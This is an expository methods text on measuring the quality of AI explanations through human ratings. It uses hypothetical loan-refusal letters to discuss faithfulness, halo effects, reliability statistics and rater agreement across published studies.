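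Researchers can control faithfulness exactly if they build the system themselves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, generated wavy curves and hid a peak or a valley in each. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature alone, and a coloured band showed participants which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. The band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true feature, depending on the participant's group. To reduce the coverage, the researchers shifted the band sideways and changed nothing else about it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more.

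Participants predicted 69.0% of the classifications correctly with the fully faithful band, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the band became less faithful. Guessing would have given 50%. Yet 37% of the people with the least faithful band agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the fully faithful one. Many participants evidently could not tell that the explanation was misleading. The study has no accuracy ratings because the researchers considered Hoffman's accuracy item unsuited to the task and left it out.

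Accurate predictions also don't prove that someone has understood the system. Of the 23 participants with the fully faithful band who got at least 80% right, only 12 could name the feature that the AI used. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a faithful explanation was always correct about the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying faithfulness and correctness separately, which would show how people react to a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision like Ana's.

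In an earlier study with simulated robots, *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) could check explanations against the strategies they had given the robots, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. About half of the explanations from one method contained invented facts or reasoning. Forty participants compared these explanations with those from a better method, and the inventions made no significant difference to which they preferred. The participants may have missed the inventions or not minded them, and their preferences don't show which.

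### Perceived accuracy as a measure of belief

Despite these problems, it is worth asking ordinary readers whether an explanation seems accurate, because they act on what they believe. Ana knows she has never missed a payment, so she will probably dispute her letter and may get the error corrected. Ben has no reason to doubt his letter, so he may spend a year paying off his debts and apply again, only for the system to refuse him because of his postcode.

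An applicant's rating is direct evidence of what the applicant believes, and no check against records could replace it. But researchers should call it something like "perceived accuracy" and report that participants believed the explanations, not that the explanations were accurate. A high average is not always a good result, because perceived accuracy should be high for true explanations and low for false ones. Researchers should therefore report the two separately, as *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* did for the chatbot's statements. If the lender rewrote Ben's letter to be more convincing, its perceived accuracy would rise and he would be even less likely to discover the real reason.

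## Whether the ratings are distinct and whether they track understanding

Ben, who believes the letter about his debts, may also rate it as detailed and free of padding because he thinks it is a good letter overall. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores they give to separate qualities. If the effect is strong, a designer learns little more from ratings of detail, irrelevance and accuracy than from asking users whether the explanation is good.

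The argument that separate scores record one impression runs as follows:

1. Readers form an overall impression of an explanation, which may depend on its fluency or on whether they like the decision.
2. Judging each quality separately takes effort and, for accuracy, evidence that most raters lack.
3. Raters therefore answer every item partly from the overall impression.
4. If they do, their scores on the items will rise and fall together.
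5. In actual studies, scores on separate items do rise and fall together.

The first three premises have some support. In Hosking's study, for example, the raters who marked off-topic answers as less factual seem to have let one fault affect their judgement of another. The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is weak, because the scores would also rise and fall together if explanations that were good in one way tended to be good in the others.

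In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this problem for ratings of people. Pleasant people might really be better looking on average, so a correlation between ratings of pleasantness and looks can't show that one influenced the other. In their experiment, 118 students watched one of two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched without sound and rated his appearance almost the same in both versions, so the difference came from what he said. Most participants denied that liking him had affected their other ratings, which suggests that researchers can't detect a halo effect by asking raters about it.

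### Five ratings of 85 explanations

The clearest recent example of ratings that correlate is *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, in which 167 participants rated 85 counterfactual explanations. Each explanation was for a prediction of whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was or whether a patient had heart disease. Each was a table comparing the original case with an altered one that would get a different prediction. Every participant rated 12 explanations, which gave 2,004 sets of ratings.

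Participants answered five questions about each explanation: whether the predicted class was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers move together, was 0.88. Liedeker and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of their variance as possible. That sum captured 74.1%, compared with about 20% if the five ratings had been unrelated. They concluded that the questions measured a single notion of quality, and averaged the answers into one score.

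The study has no question about irrelevant content, and its accuracy question is about the system's decision, not the explanation. It therefore can't show whether raters distinguish detail, irrelevance and accuracy. Satisfaction is also an overall judgement, so one would expect it to correlate with the other ratings.

Liedeker and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven computed metrics, such as how many inputs the explanation changed. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variance, and the other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

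The separate datasets gave conflicting results. For mushrooms, the metrics for the number, size and diversity of the changes correlated negatively with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity was among the metrics that correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

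The meaning of each correlation's sign is uncertain, because 1 on the answer scale meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the scores before analysing them. They interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if they did. Their published averages look unreversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and the other four qualities average between 2.12 and 2.20. If these scores were reversed, participants found the explanations poor and especially hard to understand, which is less believable than finding them fairly good and especially easy to understand. If the correlations also used unreversed scores, participants preferred mushroom explanations with more changes. The change of sign between datasets, the alpha and the 74.1% do not depend on whether the scores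 were reversed.

Domnich and colleagues found more structure in their ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between items. Feasibility, consistency, trust, fairness and completeness all belonged mainly to one factor. Understandability was almost the only item in another factor, perhaps because it covered only the phrasing. Complexity was almost unrelated to the main factor (a loading of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). As in their regression, this apparent independence may come from the two-sided scale.

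### Other reasons for ratings to agree

Even if raters judged each quality independently, with no halo effect, their ratings could be strongly correlated because the qualities themselves may occur together. A program that invents facts may also ramble, and a counterfactual that proposes a bizarre change is likely to be both implausible and unsatisfying.

Similar wording could also have raised the correlations between the ratings. Four of the five questions in the mushroom study began by asking whether "the provided explanation" had some desirable quality, and all five had the same answer options. A hurried participant could have given all five the same answer without forming any impression of the explanation.

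*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interview ratings, points out that a halo effect can make specific ratings more valid if the overall impression is a good guide to them. For example, an applicant who has noticed two mistakes in a letter has good reason to doubt its other figures. But the designer can't tell from the applicant's scores which figures are wrong.

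### Why a high alpha doesn't settle the question

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a total score, not an index of how many factors the items reflect. A questionnaire that measures several unrelated things can still have a high alpha if it has enough items on each. For example, suppose a questionnaire has six items each on detail, irrelevance and accuracy, and that items on the same quality correlate at 0.7 while items on different qualities do not correlate at all. The average correlation between items is then about 0.21, which gives an alpha of 0.82, a value most researchers would call good. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites a similar calculation in which three independent dimensions give an alpha of 0.64 with 18 items but 0.28 with six.

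The mushroom study had only one item per quality, so its high alpha can't have arisen this way. The 74.1% is also direct evidence that the five ratings largely moved together. But with single items, the other 26% of the variance is hard to interpret, since it could reflect real distinctions between the qualities or just careless answers. With two or more items per quality, researchers could check whether answers about the same quality agree more closely than answers about different ones.

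### Correlations across people and across explanations

Two ratings can correlate because some explanations are better than others or because some raters are more generous. In a hypothetical study, each of four letters gives a reason that is either specific or vague and either true or false, with one letter for each combination. A specific letter deserves a 4 for detail and a vague one a 2, while a true letter deserves a 4 for accuracy and a false one a 2. Half of the raters are lenient and add a point to every score, and the other half are harsh and subtract a point.

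Detail and accuracy ratings correlate perfectly among the people who read any one letter, because lenient raters give higher scores for both. The correlation is zero across the average scores of the four letters, and 0.5 when all the individual ratings are pooled. These raters distinguished the two qualities perfectly and differed only in leniency, but a researcher who saw only the pooled correlation might suspect a halo effect.

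Domnich and colleagues found groups of generally high and generally low raters in their data, so this concern is realistic. Liedeker and colleagues do not say whether their alpha of 0.88 describes individual answers or the averages for each explanation. Their published standard deviations imply an alpha of about 0.90 for the averages, close enough that the reported figure could be either. Studies should report both kinds of correlation, though even a strong correlation across explanations could mean that the qualities really occur together.

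### An experiment with eight letters

Researchers can rule out that possibility by writing explanations in which the three faults occur independently. This is a 2×2×2 design, which has two levels of each of three factors. Here are four letters to the applicant whose debts were the real reason for the refusal, and who has never missed a payment:

| | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "We refused your application because your debt payments take 48% of your income. Our limit is 40%." | "We refused your application because you missed three loan payments in the past year. Our limit is one." |
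| Vague | "We refused your application because of your debts." | "We refused your application because of your payment history." |

Adding the two useless sentences from version C to each letter makes eight in all. Raters also need the applicant's records and the system's decision log to judge accuracy.

The effect of a fault on an item is the average score of the four letters with that fault minus the average of the four without it. Three faults and three items give nine effects. The table uses invented figures to show two extreme patterns on a five-point scale. The irrelevance item is reverse-scored so that higher is always better.

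| Pattern | Fault | Detail item | Irrelevance item (reversed) | Accuracy item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items work | Vague reason | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items work | Padding | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Items work | False reason | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Halo dominates | Vague reason | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Halo dominates | Padding | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Halo dominates | False reason | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

If the items work as intended, each fault lowers only the score for the quality it affects. If a halo effect dominates, each fault lowers all three scores equally, depending on how much it harms the overall impression. Real results would probably fall between these patterns. For example, if a false reason lowered accuracy by 2 points and detail by 0.5, the detail item would still be usable, but a small difference in detail scores between a true explanation and a false one would be weak evidence that one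 was more detailed.

The pattern could also show what kind of halo effect is at work. *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) compared three accounts and found the first, in which a general impression affects every rating, the most defensible. In the second, one striking quality affects the other ratings, so a false reason might worsen every rating while padding worsened only the irrelevance rating. In the third, raters fail to tell certain qualities apart, so they might mark a padded letter down for both detail and irrelevance but not for accuracy.

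The design uses participants efficiently because every letter is used to estimate all nine effects. With 160 raters who read one letter each, each effect compares two groups of 80. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of each effect is 1.2 × √(2/80), or about 0.19. The study would almost certainly detect an unwanted effect of 0.8 but could easily miss one of 0.3.

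Some departures from the ideal pattern would not be a problem. A false reason is harder to recognise when it is vague, so falsehood may lower the accuracy score less in the vague letters. The order of the items can also matter. The review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites evidence that the order of criteria influences halo effects. Researchers could randomise the order, or have some raters answer only one item. If a false reason lowers the detail score even for people who never saw the accuracy item, they can't have been copying an earlier answer.

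In a related experiment on literary style, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) kept the texts the same and changed who had supposedly written them. People and AI models praised whichever text was labelled "Human-authored" on most criteria, but the label had less effect on their judgements of clarity and coherence. If ratings of explanations behave similarly, a halo effect may influence some items less than others, so researchers should test each item separately.

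### When to combine the scores

Averaging the items is reasonable when a study aims to measure how good an explanation seems overall and the items have been shown to correlate across explanations. The average then has less random error than a single rating. Researchers must first score all the items in the same direction, so they need to convert a detail scale that runs from "too little" to "too much" into distance from "about right".

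Researchers can also combine distinct qualities into one score, as a school combines marks in maths and history. The items then don't need to correlate, so a low alpha is not a problem, but the researchers have to justify the weights. With equal weights, a false reason counts no more than two sentences of padding. Equal weights also dilute each fault, since a 2-point drop in accuracy lowers the average of three items by only 0.67.

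A single overall score still depends on how much weight raters give each quality. Hosking and colleagues found that overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. For loan refusals, it would be better to check each explanation against the records first, then compare overall scores only among those that pass. Researchers should still publish the separate scores.

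### Satisfied users and successful users

Even if the three items were distinct, high scores would not show that readers understood the system. In the Social Security study, people were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, but those who got useful explanations chose better claiming ages on the test. Shymanski and colleagues treat this kind of test performance as evidence of a person's mental model, or working idea of how the system reaches its answers.

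People given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people given none, but their average error was not significantly lower, perhaps because of how the study calculated the bonus. Each year of error reduced the payment by a quarter of the maximum bonus, so someone who was off by four years and someone who was off by eight both earned nothing. A few very large errors can therefore affect the average error much more than the average bonus. The group given empty explanations performed about as well as the group given none, with average errors within half a year of each other and bonuses within a tenth of the maximum.

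Participants rated their enjoyment of the agent and its "explanatory power", for example whether its explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. Useful explanations scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than empty ones on explanatory power. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the data did not show that the two groups were equivalent either. Users may therefore notice some of the difference between useful and empty explanations when asked about understanding instead of enjoyment.

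People who gave higher ratings for explanatory power also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), whereas satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). However, participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and answered the survey afterwards, so some may have done well for other reasons and credited the explanations. Researchers could avoid this by collecting the ratings before the test. They could also ask again afterwards, since Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested.

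Other studies have found weak links between ratings and performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent, then rate its explanations on 30 items. The total score correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with the number of correct answers. People who received no explanations still averaged 158 on a scale from 30 to 210, well above the midpoint of 120. Some of them may have been rating the agent's advice, but people can evidently give high scores on this scale without receiving an explanation.

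In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations improved people's opinion of a model's response and made them more likely to adopt its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

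Domnich and colleagues describe one study in which counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction without improving people's predictions of the system, and another in which they improved comprehension without reliably increasing confidence or trust. A designer who kept only the highest-rated explanations could therefore discard some that help people understand the system better.

### Language models as stand-ins for readers

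*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations from figures showing how much each input had contributed to the forecast. In an earlier study, such explanations had received automated quality scores of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. The same two models then stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

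| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Repeat that task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with altered inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
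| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant, but three favoured the explanations by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The models had the figures behind each explanation in both conditions, so the experiments tested whether prose added anything to the figures.

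The second experiment also included explanations from a different forecast. The models' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues take this as a sign that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did.

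For the corrupted data, they conclude that the explanations gave false reassurance. The signal detection measures used earlier for planted errors help show how. The models' ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones (d′) barely changed, at 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them, but their reluctance to call a forecast unreliable (the criterion) rose from 1.08 to 1.58. These estimates are rough because the models rarely rejected a normal forecast, but they suggest that the explanations made the models less suspicious without making them worse at telling the forecasts apart. A user with corrupted data would be harmed either way, though a warning to be more suspicious might help.

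Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that results from language models are not direct evidence about people. Their study is a useful supplement to the human research because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. A similar experiment with human readers could do the same.

### Satisfaction as a goal

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to teach anything. Shymanski and colleagues, summarising a review by Lopes and others, call satisfaction a very direct measure "since the goal of explanations is to provide satisfaction to users". Someone who asks why a music service recommended a song may only want a brief reason to satisfy their curiosity. Testing how well they can predict the next recommendation would measure something they never wanted. Even a refused applicant may value a considerate letter for its own sake, and only they can report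 whether it felt considerate.

The reply is sound for uses like these, but satisfaction is still not a substitute for understanding. According to the same review, lay people's satisfaction is a less useful guide to quality than that of experts, who know more about the subject and the system. Explanation satisfaction is also a feeling of having understood, and most people want that feeling to be correct. Ben would probably stop being satisfied with his letter if he learned about the postcode.

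## What a wide spread of scores says about reliability

Most rating studies publish a mean and a standard deviation for each item. A large standard deviation can come from unreliable ratings, but it can also come from real differences in quality between explanations, which the study set out to detect. A wide spread has four common causes, and each produces its own pattern when raters score several explanations.

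| Cause | Example | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations differ | One letter gives the debt ratio, another says "financial profile" | Most raters give the same letters high scores |
| Raters differ in severity | One rater seldom goes above 3 | That rater's scores are low for every letter |
| Raters want different things | A loan officer wants the calculation, an applicant wants one sentence | Raters prefer different letters, and would do so again |
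| Raters answer carelessly | Someone clicks without reading | The same rater scores the same letter differently the second time |

A single standard deviation for all the scores combines the different causes of spread. Suppose that in each of two studies, four people rate a specific letter and a vague one for detail.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, specific letter | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
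| First study, vague letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second study, specific letter | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second study, vague letter | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both studies have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.14. In the first, the raters agree perfectly and the whole spread comes from the difference between the letters. In the second, it all comes from differences between the raters, so we can't tell from the scores which letter has more detail.

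### The largest possible standard deviation

The mean limits how far scores can spread. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation at a mean of m can be no larger than

√((5 − m)(m − 1))

Every score x is between 1 and 5, so (5 − x)(x − 1) = 6x − x² − 5 is never negative. Averaging this over all the scores shows that the mean of x² is at most 6m − 5, where m is the mean score. The variance is the mean of x² minus m², so it is at most 6m − 5 − m² = (5 − m)(m − 1).

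The limit is 2 at a mean of 3, 1.73 at a mean of 4 and 1.32 at a mean of 4.5. Scores reach it only if every one of them is a 1 or a 5. (The formula divides by the number of scores. Dividing by one less, as researchers usually do, gives slightly higher values in small samples, such as the 2.14 above.)

On a five-point scale, a standard deviation of 1.2 is unremarkable at a mean of 3 but close to the maximum at a mean of 4.5. In the second case, most raters must have chosen 5 while a few chose scores near the bottom. Those few may have strongly disliked the explanation, or they may have misread a reverse-scored item. Random clicking typically produces a mean near 3 and a standard deviation near 1.41, the values that result from choosing all five answers equally often. Real opinions can produce the same figures, so the figures are only a reason to look more closely.

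### Equal means with opposite meanings

Suppose that 20 people rate the detail of each of two letters:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Second letter | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1.97 |

Both letters have a mean score of 3, but that score describes only the first letter's readers well. Nearly all of them found the letter middling, so a designer could try adding to it. The second letter satisfied half of its readers and nobody found it middling, so the designer needs to find out who the other half were and what they missed.

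Averaging also assumes that the steps between answers are equal. A rater may move easily from 3 to 4 but keep 5 for something exceptional. Ordinal regression avoids this assumption by using only the order of the answers. Its most common form, ordered logit, treats each rater's opinion as a point on a continuous line, which four thresholds divide into five answers. The chance of a score of k or lower is

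P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τₖ − η))

where τₖ is the threshold above answer k and η is higher for explanations that raters like more. The model estimates both from the data.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2. For a letter with an η of 0, the model predicts that 12% of raters will choose 5 and 38% will choose 4 or 5. For a letter with an η of 1, the shares are 27% and 62%. At every threshold, the odds of a score above it are e (about 2.7) times as high for the second letter.

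*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used ordered logit for an outcome that is hard to average. Participants reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose which German law each post broke. A correct choice scored 0, a near miss 1, a related but wrong law 2 and an irrelevant law 3. Nobody can say whether the step from 0 to 1 is as serious as the step from 2 to 3. Some participants had an AI assistant that recommended one law, and others had one that gave arguments for and against several. When the assistant's error was a near miss, the second group's odds of scoring above each threshold were about a fifth of the first group's (odds ratio 0.22).

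The same researchers analysed five-point ratings of the participants' written reasons with both averages and ordered logit, and reached the same conclusions either way, so averages can be good enough in practice. Ordered logit also doesn't solve the problem of the two letters, because the basic model gives each letter a single η, and both would get about the same one. Researchers have to look at the distributions first, then let the spread differ between letters or add a term for each rater's severity.

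### Agreement and reliability

Agreement is how closely raters' scores match. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. Either can be high when the other is low.

A strict rater might give four letters 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a lenient one gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give a letter the same score, but they rank the letters identically. Two other raters might score 20 good letters and both give 5 to 18 of them. For each of the remaining two, one rater gives 5 and the other gives 4. These raters agree on 90% of the letters, but their scores don't consistently show which letters are better.

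Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance. It is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, which concerns items instead of raters. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters of the same explanation and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. For scores that researchers treat as equally spaced, disagreement is the average squared difference. The strict and lenient raters always differ by 1, so Dₒ is 1. Random pairs of their eight scores have an average squared difference of 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. For the raters of the 20 good letters, alpha is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Alpha also has versions for ordered categories and copes with missing scores, which suits online studies where each person rates only some of the explanations.

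Intraclass correlations (ICCs) measure reliability more directly. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the general idea as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Let E be the variance between explanations, R the variance between raters in average severity, and U everything left over. Then

ICC(2,1) = E / (E + R + U)

ICC(2,k) = E / (E + (R + U)/k)

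The 2 in ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) stands for a model in which both the explanations and the raters are random samples. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average score from k raters who all score every explanation.

### How a standard deviation of 1.10 can mean two things

Suppose the scores in a study of refusal letters have a variance of 0.15 from explanations, 0.30 from raters and 0.75 from everything else. The total is 1.20, so a single score has a standard deviation of √1.20, or about 1.10. One rater's reliability is 0.15/1.20 = 0.125. Averaging over raters does not change the 0.15 but divides the other 1.05 by the number of raters.

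| Raters per explanation | Unwanted variance in the average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.044 | 0.77 |
| 63 | 0.017 | 0.90 |

One person's score is almost useless for choosing between these letters, while the average score from 24 people is fairly dependable. The standard deviation of individual scores is 1.10 in both cases. A study with variances of 0.90 for explanations, 0.10 for raters and 0.20 for the remainder would have the same standard deviation, but a single rater's reliability would be 0.75. The standard deviation alone therefore can't show whether ratings are reliable.

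If every rater scores every letter, a harsh rater doesn't change the ranking, because all the averages fall equally. A researcher who only wants the ranking can therefore leave R out of the formula, which gives a consistency ICC of 0.17 for one rater, 0.50 for five and 0.83 for 24. But R has to stay in if the lender will use only letters that average at least 4, or if different people rate different letters. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and agreement ICCs when they differ, because the gap shows how much of the disagreement comes from severity. For the strict and lenient raters above, the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 0.77.

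Reporting only that "the ICC was 0.83" is therefore ambiguous. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the statistic, and the same set of variances in this example gives values from 0.125 to 0.90.

### What an average can and can't fix

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested whether averages become as reliable as the theory predicts. They used a set of 353 word pairs, each rated by 13 people for similarity of meaning. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. They then recruited two new groups of raters to score the same pairs. Single ratings from the two groups agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings with an alpha of 0.940.

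The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this gain from the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Wong and Paritosh could use the formula to predict the reliability of larger groups accurately from only two ratings per word pair. A researcher can therefore run a small pilot and work out how many raters the full study needs, provided the estimate of r is good. The word pairs range from near-synonyms to unrelated words, which makes r higher than it would be for a set of similar explanations. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the reliability of one rater, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the scores that people will use.

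*Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* shows a similar jump in reliability from single ratings to averages. Players of a game rated the completeness and accuracy of the same six objects. In one group of 265 players, the reliability of a single rating was 0.51 for completeness and 0.31 for accuracy, while the averages were almost perfectly reliable for both. But with so many raters, even a weak shared tendency produces a very stable average, and that tendency may be a shared mistake.

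A high ICC(2,k) means that another group of raters of the same size, drawn from the same population, would probably give similar averages, but those averages could still be wrong. If 24 people read Ben's letter, which gives his debts as the reason for a refusal that was really due to his postcode, all 24 may rate it as accurate. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a study of ratings of news articles, therefore overstates what ICC(2,k) measures when it describes it as the extent to which the average is "a reliable representation of the true quality of each article". The model also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population, whereas the news study used selected experts.

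Averaging also causes a problem when groups of raters want different things. Suppose that 12 loan officers and 12 applicants rate a technical letter and a plain one. Every officer gives the technical letter 4 and the plain one 2, and every applicant does the opposite. Both letters average 3. The formula puts all of this disagreement into U, the remainder, as if it were noise, so reliability is zero even though the raters within each group agree perfectly. Recruiting another 1,000 people in the same proportions would only make the researchers more certain of an average that matches neither group's ratings. The obvious remedy is to send each group the letter it prefers.

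Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) write in *ACORN*, a study of explanation ratings, that disagreement may be a feature of the data that reflects the diversity of human opinions. In Feustel's study, for instance, only the AI experts rated the templates as clearly more accurate than the language model's answers, which a single average would have hidden. Researchers should choose which groups of raters to compare before they see the scores, because trying enough ways of dividing raters will eventually produce two groups that seem to disagree.

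### Repeating a study with low agreement

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) reported low agreement among their raters. They trained models to explain verdicts on political claims by selecting sentences from journalists' long fact-checks. Three annotators ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims: the journalist's own summary, one from a model trained only to explain, and one from a model trained jointly to explain and to judge the claim. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy, −0.1 for non-contradiction and 0.32 for overall quality. By the convention they cite, values between 0.67 and 0.8 count as adequate.

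Because the annotators could give tied ranks, some of their disagreement came from differences in how strict they were. On coverage, one annotator's average ranks for the three kinds of explanation were between 1.21 and 1.42, which means that many explanations tied for first place, while another's were between 1.74 and 2.16. On non-contradiction, two annotators gave the journalists' summaries average ranks of 1.13 and 1.03, close to the best possible, while the third gave them 2.18. With only three annotators, one person who understands a criterion differently can push alpha below zero.

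Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the task may be too difficult for people. The explanations may also have been too similar, since all three came from the same article. When explanations differ little, reliability is low however carefully people rate them. Annotators also disagreed on a task with a right answer. When two of them read the same summary by a journalist and judged whether the claim was true, they gave different answers 47% of the time.

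Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the coverage rankings with three new annotators, all doctoral students with experience of fact-checking research. The original data did not quite match the published description, because some annotators had assessed about 80 items and others only 39, with gaps. Loakman and Lin therefore recalculated the original alpha for the 40 claims they used and got 0.27, almost the same as the published 0.26. Their new annotators reached 0.35, which is still low.

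| Average coverage rank (1 is best) | Journalist's summary | Model trained only to explain | Model trained to explain and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| New annotators | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 |

The main result held despite the low agreement. The gap between the two models was 0.21 in the original study and 0.20 in the repeat, and all six annotators gave the model trained on both tasks the better average rank. One new annotator ranked that model above the journalists. The result could hold because alpha measures how well single rankings match, while each average combines about 120 rankings.

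Rankings of individual explanations are much less reliable. The average ranks from the two panels correlated at only 0.54. This is about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts if alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater. The formula gives a reliability of 0.53 for the original panel of three and 0.62 for the new one. A designer could use these rankings to choose a model, but not to decide which explanation of a particular claim covers it best.

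### Anchored scales and trained annotators

Much higher agreement is possible. In Sekwenz's study, two trained annotators rated the reasons people wrote when reporting illegal posts, a task similar to rating an AI system's explanations. The annotators used an anchored scale, which describes what each score means. For coverage of the legal elements, 1 meant none, 3 meant about half and 5 meant all of them.

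| Quality rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of legal elements | 0.76 | 82% | 86% |
| Proportionality of reasoning | 0.82 | 86% | 89% |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 75% | 79% |
| Overall quality | 0.69 | 80% | 83% |

The annotators usually gave the same score, but when they differed, it was mostly by at least two points. On coverage, they gave different scores to about 18% of the reports, and to 14% they gave scores at least two points apart. If they had only disagreed about where "most" ends and "all" begins, more of the differences would probably have been one point. Perhaps they understood some reports quite differently, or the anchors misled them. A score of 2 meant "few elements covered (1–2)" and a score of 4 meant more than half, so a report that covered two out of three elements fitted both.

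These alphas do not prove that training and anchors would have made the ratings in the fact-checking study reliable. Reports by members of the public can range from a single word to a full legal argument, and such large differences raise alpha by themselves. High agreement also doesn't show that an item measures only one quality. The item with the highest alpha combined three, asking whether a report was "clear, accurate, and legally proportional".

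A researcher could anchor the rating scale for a refusal letter's detail by defining 1 as "gives no reason", 3 as "names a reason without figures" and 5 as "names a reason and gives the figures behind it". Raters would probably agree more closely, but they would be applying the researcher's idea of sufficient detail. An applicant who found the figures confusing could no longer give the letter a lower score for that.

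Training involves the same trade-off and takes more work. Crowdworkers for *ACORN* had to pass a test and complete trial rounds, during which the researchers clarified their guidelines. The researchers then chose the final 28 by hand. People selected and trained this way are well suited to judging whether an explanation contains a false statement, but they are poor substitutes for applicants when the aim is to learn whether an ordinary reader has been told enough, because training removes some of the differences between readers that the study should measure.

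### Asking the same question twice

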